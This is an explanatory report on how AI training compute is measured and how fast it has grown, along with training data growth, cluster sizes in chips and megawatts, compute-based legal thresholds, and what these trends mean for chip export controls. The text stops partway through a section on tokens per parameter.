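# Growth of AI training compute, data and computing clusters, and how long chip controls stay useful

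## What is training compute, and how is it measured?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format computers use to store numbers with fractional parts. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 31 followed by 22 zeros. Epoch AI, a research organisation whose database covers more than 2,700 models, estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took perhaps 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, about 5 × 10²⁶. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations it performs per second.

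Chip controls are government rules that require a licence to export advanced AI chips or the tools and memory used to make them, or to provide remote access to the chips. How much difference the controls make, and for how long, depends on how much compute it takes to train a leading model, how fast that amount is rising, and how quickly chips and training methods improve.

### Counting the arithmetic

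A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The model processes text as tokens, units of roughly three-quarters of an English word. In the forward pass, it takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. During training, the computer then compares this prediction with the actual next token and, in the backward pass, works back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change to make the prediction slightly better.

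Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further, for instance with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task such as a maths problem, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Inference, the use of the finished model to produce answers, needs only forward passes. For example, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by putting examples of each task into the prompt, without changing any parameters.

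The cost of pre-training follows from counting what happens to one parameter and one token. In the forward pass the parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because at each layer of the model the computer has to work out both how the error depends on that layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. That adds 4 FLOP, and the total is 6:

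training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues did the same calculation and left out attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a passage to one another, because it typically made up less than 10% of the total. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the same rule and also left out attention, which is safe as long as the passages are not very long relative to the size of the model.

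By the same reasoning, inference takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 would have to process 900 billion tokens for its users before inference had used as much compute as pre-training. Reinforcement learning involves both inference and training. Each token the model generates in an attempt takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and each token the developer then trains on takes another 6, so the simple formula underestimates the training compute of a model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning.

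Many recent models are sparse, meaning that only some of their parameters process any given token. For these models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, counts only the active parameters in the formula. The number of parameters alone is also a poor guide to compute. In guidelines for companies that fall under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) calculates the training compute of a model with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. The result is 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, around two-fifths of the GPT-3 figure, although GPT-3 has nearly 300 times as many parameters.

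Training compute figures also depend on what is counted. The European Commission asks companies with the largest models to add up pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of any private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Companies need not count failed experiments, exploratory research or safety evaluations. In distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, they need not count the stronger model's training, so a distilled model can have a modest figure even if the stronger model took far more compute to train. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* likewise recommends leaving out the trial runs that come before the final one. Training compute is therefore a good deal less than the compute a lab needs to develop a model, which includes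 the experiments used to plan the final run.

### Counting chip time

The other method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a training run uses 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, an AI chip that first shipped in 2022, for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed, the run uses 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This happens to match Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025.

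Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves, and it is the weakest part of this method. A chip's data sheet lists its speed when every part of the processor is busy. Real runs are slower because processors wait for data from memory, which has not sped up as much as they have, and for results from other chips over the network. Some of the work also does not divide evenly. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%, which gives a total between 2.6 × 10²⁶ and 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the example above.

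Number format also affects the amount of compute recorded. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, because shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data movement. Epoch AI and the European Commission count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so a developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can record up to twice the FLOP from the same chips in the same time, without necessarily getting twice the benefit.

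Epoch AI prefers to count arithmetic operations where it can, because this avoids guessing at utilisation. For the few models whose developers published enough information to try both methods, the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

### How far off the estimates can be

These methods work well when developers publish the inputs, but leading labs now often withhold them. Epoch AI sorts its entries into three grades of confidence, each with a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. The range is a factor of 3 either way if the details are public, 10 if the estimator has to make a substantial assumption, and 31 if the estimate rests almost wholly on plausible guesses about hardware and training time.

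GPT-4 is in the last group because its estimate relies on second-hand reports. Taken literally, the range runs from about twice the compute of GPT-3 to more than the best estimate for Grok 4. That probably overstates the uncertainty somewhat, since the grade reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size. Still, a comparison between two secretive labs' models is unreliable if it depends on a factor of 2 or 3. Developers know much more about their own models, and the European Commission expects their estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

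When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits curves to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses those curves to estimate how much compute the other model would have needed to score as well. This method assumes that the model's developer is about as efficient as other labs. The estimates can't serve as evidence of how compute affects performance, because they are based on an assumed relationship between the two, and Epoch AI advises analysts to exclude them from studies of that question.

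A trend across hundreds of models is more reliable than the estimate for any single model, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. This holds only if the estimates are not too high or too low on average, as Epoch AI assumes.

### Converting growth rates

Writers on this subject express growth in three ways: as a multiple per year, as orders of magnitude per year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), and as a doubling time. For a quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year:

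- orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *g*
- doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ *g*

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.70), or a doubling about every 5.2 months (12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699).

| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
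|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.30 | 12 months | 8× |
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 9.1 months | 16× |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 64× |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 125× |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 1,000× |

The conversion also turns a gap in compute into a gap in time. At fivefold growth a year, a threefold difference between two models is about eight months of progress, a tenfold difference is 17 months, and a 31-fold difference is just over two years. The error ranges above convert to time in the same way, so an estimate of a lab's lag based on one poorly documented model could be wrong by a couple of years.

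### Chips, clusters and megawatts

Companies usually use several kinds of chip, so analysts convert their total computing capacity into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, which is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia's later GB200 equals 2.53 H100s by this measure, and Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion FLOP/s, equals 0.66.

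H100-equivalents compare chips by the peak speeds on their data sheets, but two chips with the same peak speed can do very different amounts of real work because their memory, network links and software differ. The mismatch is worst in inference for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how widely agent workloads vary in the memory bandwidth and capacity they need for each unit of computation. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, found while designing a benchmark for such work that long sessions fill the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor and force operators to move data between machines. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. A tally of H100-equivalents would have missed the difference,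 a further factor of about 1.8. That finding concerns inference, and the gap for training may well be smaller.

A cluster is a large number of AI chips connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job. The network has to be fast because the chips must constantly exchange results during training. Companies and analysts state the size of big clusters in megawatts as well as in chips. One reason is that electricity is itself a bottleneck. A site that draws 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) uses as much as around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Another reason is that outsiders can estimate a site's power use, while a chip count is much easier to keep secret. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so Epoch AI's researchers measure the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images and check the result against building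 permits.

Epoch AI converts megawatts to chips by assuming that each H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would therefore need about 145 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility, including cooling and other overheads, needs around 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, or close to 190 megawatts in this example. Announcements do not always make clear which of the two figures they give. Newer chips also perform more computation per watt. A megawatt of computing equipment can support about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to match about 1,210 H100s.

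OpenAI's total capacity, spread over many sites, is a useful test of the conversion from power to computing capacity. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing is 1.64 million.

### Why labs want more of it

Labs buy compute on this scale because its effect is predictable. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss fell smoothly, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided that the model and its dataset grew together (later work revised the right balance between them). At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by about 11%. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute,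 but it is an empirical fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor below which loss cannot fall and notes that the slope differs from one setting to another. Lower loss tends to go with better results on many practical tasks, as Brown and colleagues noted, and a lab can forecast the improvement before it spends the money. To keep loss falling at a steady rate, a lab has to multiply its compute every year, because adding the same number of chips each time would reduce loss by less and less.

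## How fast has training compute grown, and what drove the growth?

Labs have multiplied their training compute year after year since about 2010. The largest known training run of 2025 took about a billion times as many operations as AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model that helped start the deep learning boom. That is an average increase of roughly fivefold a year. Published estimates of annual growth range from about threefold to more than tenfold, because researchers counted different models and started from different years.

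### Early measurements

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez made the first widely known measurement in 2018, in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which later work usually cites as *AI and Compute*. They picked well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. They counted the arithmetic where they could and otherwise estimated it from chip time, usually assuming 33% utilisation. They could use both methods for AlexNet, which researchers at the University of Toronto had trained for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips originally built for video games. Counting the arithmetic gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and chip time gave 5.0 × 10¹⁷.

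The largest system in the sample was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that the AI lab DeepMind presented in October 2017. OpenAI estimated that it used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which means a doubling every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold growth a year. The growth came partly from better chips, but mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014 most projects used between one and eight GPUs. By 2016 large projects used 10 to 100, and adding more brought little benefit until researchers developed new methods, such as processing far more examples between updates to the model.

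OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959. Before 2012, training compute doubled only about every two years, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about that often.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that experiments growing at OpenAI's rate would soon become unaffordable. That rate also depended heavily on AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI now lists the system at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, around 200 times less than a 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet implies. The newer figure may leave out the simulated games AlphaGo Zero played against itself to learn, which took most of its compute. Without AlphaGo Zero, the system with the most training compute at the end of 2017 was GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system. GNMT took 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which comes to 6.6-fold growth a year over the five years from AlexNet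 to the end of 2017.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original sample. They plotted the logarithm of each system's training compute against its publication date and fitted straight lines, whose slopes give the growth rates. They tentatively divided the history into three eras, with compute growing in two separate groups of models after 2015.

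| Era | Models in the fit | Doubling time | Uncertainty range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17–29 months | 1.5× |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022 (regular-scale models) | 72 | 5.7 months | 4–9 months | 4.3× |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 8–17 months | 2.3× |

The change of pace around 2010 is the firmest of these results, and it barely changes if the deep-learning era is taken to start in 2012 instead. The large-scale group is much less certain. It begins with AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, and consists of corporate models with 10 to 100 times the compute of their contemporaries. Sevilla and colleagues chose its members by judgement and then found a statistical rule to justify the choice. When they looked only at models that set a record, growth was equally fast before and after September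 2015.

Their paper also addresses Alex Lyzhov's 2021 claim that growth had stalled, which he based on GPT-3 having taken only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues attributed both OpenAI's very fast rate and Lyzhov's very slow one to small samples and reliance on a single trend line. Much of the disagreement stems from the figure for AlphaGo Zero. If it is too high, a trend that ends there looks too steep and one that starts there looks too flat. GPT-3 took 47 times as much compute as GNMT, which suggests that growth had slowed but not stalled.

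### Current estimates

Epoch AI now runs the same kind of regression on 428 notable models published since 2010. A model counts as notable if, for example, researchers cite it very often, it beat the previous best result on a recognised test, or many people use it. Epoch AI reports growth of 4.4-fold a year in its headline and 4.7-fold in its regression table, with a 90% range of 4.3 to 5.2 for the latter. The lower figure is within that range, and both mean a doubling in a little under six months, but over ten years the difference would compound to a factor of about two.

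Training compute for leading language models has grown slightly faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. The estimate covers models that were among the five largest when they came out.

Before 2020, language models were still catching up with larger game-playing and vision systems. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models had grown 9.5-fold a year since the middle of 2017. They started small and grew quickly once they became popular. By GPT-3, they were among the largest systems in the field, and growth among the ten largest language models then fell to about fivefold a year, though the uncertainty is wide (3.1 to 7.3).

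The same analysis found that compute growth for the largest models of all kinds slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. One possible reason is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware labs already had, so they could grow quickly until they needed about 10²² FLOP. Further growth then required new, purpose-built clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and the size of the slowdown depends on details such as whether the sample includes the two largest AlphaGo systems. Including them lowers the estimate of growth after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year.

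As a check, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3 at fourfold and fivefold growth a year. For March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, this gave 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's database lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵, between the two. This is a fairly easy test, since the growth rates come from data that include GPT-4. Someone using only the data available in 2020 would have found growth of between threefold and sevenfold a year, and projected between 7 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.

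### Record models

The table lists some of the models that set records, with Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute. AlexNet narrowly missed the record because another vision model had used 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP two months earlier. The last column gives the average growth from each model to Grok 4.

| Model | Developer and purpose | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth per year to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
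| AlexNet | University of Toronto, images | Sept 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.1× |
| GNMT | Google, translation | Sept 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 3.6× |
| AlphaStar | DeepMind, computer game | Oct 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.4× |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, language | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 4.2× |
| PaLM | Google, language | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.1× |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, language | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9× |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google, language | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.2× |
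| Grok 4 | xAI, language | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | – |

Training compute grew 5.1-fold a year from AlexNet to Grok 4, but only 3.6-fold a year if the starting point is GNMT, four years after AlexNet. GNMT was exceptionally large for 2016, using about 20 times as much compute as steady growth from AlexNet to Grok 4 would imply. This makes growth before GNMT look very fast (11-fold a year) and growth after it look slow. Over five years, 5.1-fold annual growth would multiply compute by about 3,500, while 3.6-fold growth would multiply it by about 600.

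Errors in a single estimate also matter more over short periods. If the Grok 4 figure is off by a factor of three, the growth rate since AlexNet changes by less than a tenth, while the rate since GPT-4 could be anywhere from 2.4 to 6.3 times a year. Regressions on many models avoid much of this problem, so the fivefold figure deserves more weight than a rate calculated from any two record-setting models.

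### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Growth in compute has to come from more chips, faster chips, higher utilisation or longer runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. That is 12,500 times as many chips as AlexNet used, for about 17 times as long, and an A100 is around 200 times as fast as one of AlexNet's GPUs. Multiplying these gives a factor of about 43 million, close to the factor of 45 million between the estimates in the table. The match does not independently confirm those estimates, because Epoch AI also derived its GPT-4 figure from hardware and training time.

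Epoch AI did this more systematically for models from 2018 on that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out. Because growth rates multiply, each factor's share of the total is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | about 40% |
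| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | about 27% |

Multiplied together, these rates give 3.6-fold growth a year, but the compute of the same group of models grew 4.2-fold a year. The figures differ because developers disclose different details for different models, so each rate comes from a slightly different sample. Utilisation may also have contributed. It rose about 1.1-fold a year among the models with an estimate, but there were only 22 of these, which Epoch AI considered too few to include.

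Among the five largest models, the share due to the number of chips rises to 48%. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares the 800 GPUs that Google used for one project in 2016 with the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for its Llama 3.1 405B language model in 2024.

Longer training runs have contributed less since 2020, accounting for about a fifth of the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that run length for the five largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year and their compute about fivefold, which puts the share due to longer runs at log 1.4 ÷ log 5 ≈ 21%. Epoch AI also writes that training time has contributed about a third of scaling since 2018. That matches the older top-ten analysis, in which run length grew 1.53-fold a year and the three factors together grew 3.6-fold (log 1.53 ÷ log 3.6 ≈ 33%). Using the measured growth in compute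 (4.2-fold) lowers that share to 30%. Replacing 1.53 with 1.4 then lowers it to 23%, and replacing 4.2 with 5 lowers it to 21%. Most of the difference therefore comes from the slower growth in run length in the newer sample.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

A lab that wants the best possible model by a given date has to decide when to start training. An early start gives more training time, but it ties the run to older chips and less efficient methods. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*. Each extra month of training then requires an earlier start, with everything slightly worse, and the value of a run of length *L* is proportional to

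*L* × e^(−*gL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. A longer run would do worse than a shorter one that started later, with better chips and methods, and finished on the same day.

Epoch AI assumes that chips' price-performance, the computing speed a dollar buys, improves 1.35-fold a year, and that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold, so a lab needs a third as much compute each year for the same performance. That gives *g* = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.4 per year, and the best length for a training run is 1 ÷ 1.4 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% range is 6 to 14 months, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency improves only twofold a year, the formula gives 12 months, and if it improves sixfold, less than six.

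The model assumes that progress is smooth and that a lab must choose its hardware and methods at the start. In practice, labs can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort, which is why Epoch AI left growing budgets out of its main scenario. A lab that could also switch to better methods partway through would have less reason to stop at nine months.

On current trends, the longest runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stops growing and the other factors continue as before, growth in training compute will fall from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4). To prevent that, labs would have to add chips faster, by building bigger clusters or spreading one run over several sites. OpenAI has already spread a run over several sites for GPT-4.5, which it intended as another tenfold jump. Its chief system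 architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, explained that no single cluster had enough compute for the model.

### What the growth has cost

Growth in compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models has risen 3.5-fold a year. Chip price-performance has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the fivefold trend in compute. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for about 78% of the fivefold trend (log 3.5 ÷ log 5).

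The two rates cover different periods, so the close fit is partly coincidence. Price-performance has also improved in jumps, hardly changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100.

In 2018 OpenAI believed that the hardware used for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy, and a single run used up only a fraction of the hardware's value. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. If costs have kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a record run at the end of 2026 would cost about $3 billion.

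Most of the growth in training compute came from labs buying more chips and running them for longer, and a smaller part came from better chips. Chip controls that keep a country from buying many more chips each year therefore take away its largest source of growth, even if it can still get each new generation in small numbers.

### What is known after mid-2025

The trend is much less certain from the middle of 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although the model was more than a year old. Its compute estimate for Grok 4 relies on public statements from xAI that are often vague. Epoch AI has also published two estimates for GPT-4.5, 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which differ by more than a factor of three.

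Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are rough too. For models whose compute it knew, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method works worst for the newest models, because better training techniques raise their scores and make their compute look larger than it is. Epoch AI does not use the method at all for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

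Reasoning models also changed how labs used their compute. According to Epoch AI, most language models until 2024 took about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, labs found ways to improve performance with much more post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same overall performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

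This helps explain why GPT-5, from August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and it was under pressure from competitors. Developing GPT-5 probably still took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including both experiments and final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

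GPT-5 was typical of the best-performing models. Most of those released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 took less than three times GPT-4's compute, which is growth of at most 1.6-fold a year, while the record for training compute grew about fourfold a year. For example, Willison (2025) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A lab with limited access to chips would therefore have fallen behind the largest models of those years much faster than behind the best-performing ones.

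That situation probably could not last long. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. After that, a lab could not increase it faster than its total training budget grows. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to return to its earlier trend and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

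Estimates for models from 2026 are little more than informed guesses. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the company's total compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model, treats that as roughly on the long-term trend but cites no reliable estimate for any recent model. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in late 2025 that he did not expect a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. If Greenblatt is right, a run of that size came sooner. Such a run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more, for months. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments.

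At fivefold growth a year from Grok 4, the record would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2025 and about 5 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. No public estimate confirms a run that large, though runs larger than Mythos may well exist. SpaceX said in a May 2026 filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus II, a newer and larger site than the one xAI had used before.

Spending data suggest that labs could have kept up the pace. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, those rates would buy 4.5 to 6 times as much compute each year. Training compute could grow as fast if its share of the total held steady. However, outsiders do not know how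 labs divide this spending between training and inference. Fivefold growth remains a reasonable central estimate for 2026, but there is far less evidence for it than for the 2020 to 2025 estimate.

### How many models exceed legal thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The first model above that threshold in Epoch AI's database was GPT-4, released in March 2023. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models. It thought another 22 were below the threshold but could not be sure.

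Far fewer had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's table of estimates, which runs to September 2025, lists three: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. The number has almost certainly risen since, but the available later figures are projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It based these figures on trends in investment, price-performance and run length, and on how far other models' compute has historically fallen below the largest model's. Under other assumptions about investment and the number of competing labs, the 2027 figure ranged from 10 to 80. The projections cover only notable models whose compute outsiders can estimate, and they count a model and its later variants as one.

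A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, including many well behind the largest. If the record grows fivefold a year, a threshold that once matched it is only a tenth of it after 17 months. Grok 4's training compute was 50 times the EU's threshold. Reaching that threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, would cost about $10 million at Grok 4's cost per operation, and the price halves every 1.7 years at the recent pace of chip improvement. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either supervise a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it in step with the record could miss capable models, since GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 on many tasks and probably took less compute to train.

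## How much has training data grown, and could it run out?

Training datasets have grown along with compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion in 2025, 120 times as many, which works out to growth of about 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that datasets for language models have grown faster since 2010, at 3.7-fold a year, partly because its estimate includes the years before GPT-3, when datasets started small and grew very fast.

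| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 1 billion |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Feb 2019 | 11 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 300 billion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
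| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion |

The largest datasets that developers have disclosed have hardly grown since Qwen3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese lab DeepSeek's latest models, gives 32 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 33 trillion for the larger. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the record would have passed 100 trillion by mid-2026. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that figure is doubtful because the table lists only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day. The labs with the most compute rarely publish dataset sizes, and their datasets may well have kept growing.

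Token counts are also only roughly comparable, because developers split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a South Korean model, gives a count of 12.5 trillion tokens, which would be more than 15 trillion by the other methods it compares.

### Why data has to grow with compute

A lab can spend extra compute on a larger model or on more tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most of it should go to a larger model. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times as many tokens. Many developers followed this approach, and several of the largest models of the next two years used about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size.

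Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the floor below which loss cannot fall, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the cost of having too small a model, and the third is the cost of having too little data. Training compute is C = 6ND, so for a fixed budget a larger N means a smaller D. Loss is lowest when

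- N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β))
- D grows in proportion to C^(α/(α+β))

The fitted values of α and β are close, so parameters and tokens should each grow roughly with the square root of compute, and the ratio between them stays nearly constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same result and puts the ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter.

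Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and did better on a wide range of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it on the same schedule for all their models, which distorted the results for shorter runs.

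Suppose a lab has 100 times the compute used to train Chinchilla, or 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model and the dataset would each grow tenfold, to 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. Under the older rule, the model would grow 30-fold, to 2.1 trillion parameters, and the dataset only 3.2-fold, to 4.5 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents in three ways. The estimate furthest from an even split was 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens, which would make the model grow 8-fold and the dataset 12-fold.

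If compute grows fivefold a year, data therefore has to grow about 2.2-fold a year (√5 ≈ 2.2).

### Why developers use far more than 20 tokens per parameter

The Chinchilla ratio gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that including that cost favours smaller models trained on more tokens. A model with half as many parameters costs about half as much to run each time someone uses it.

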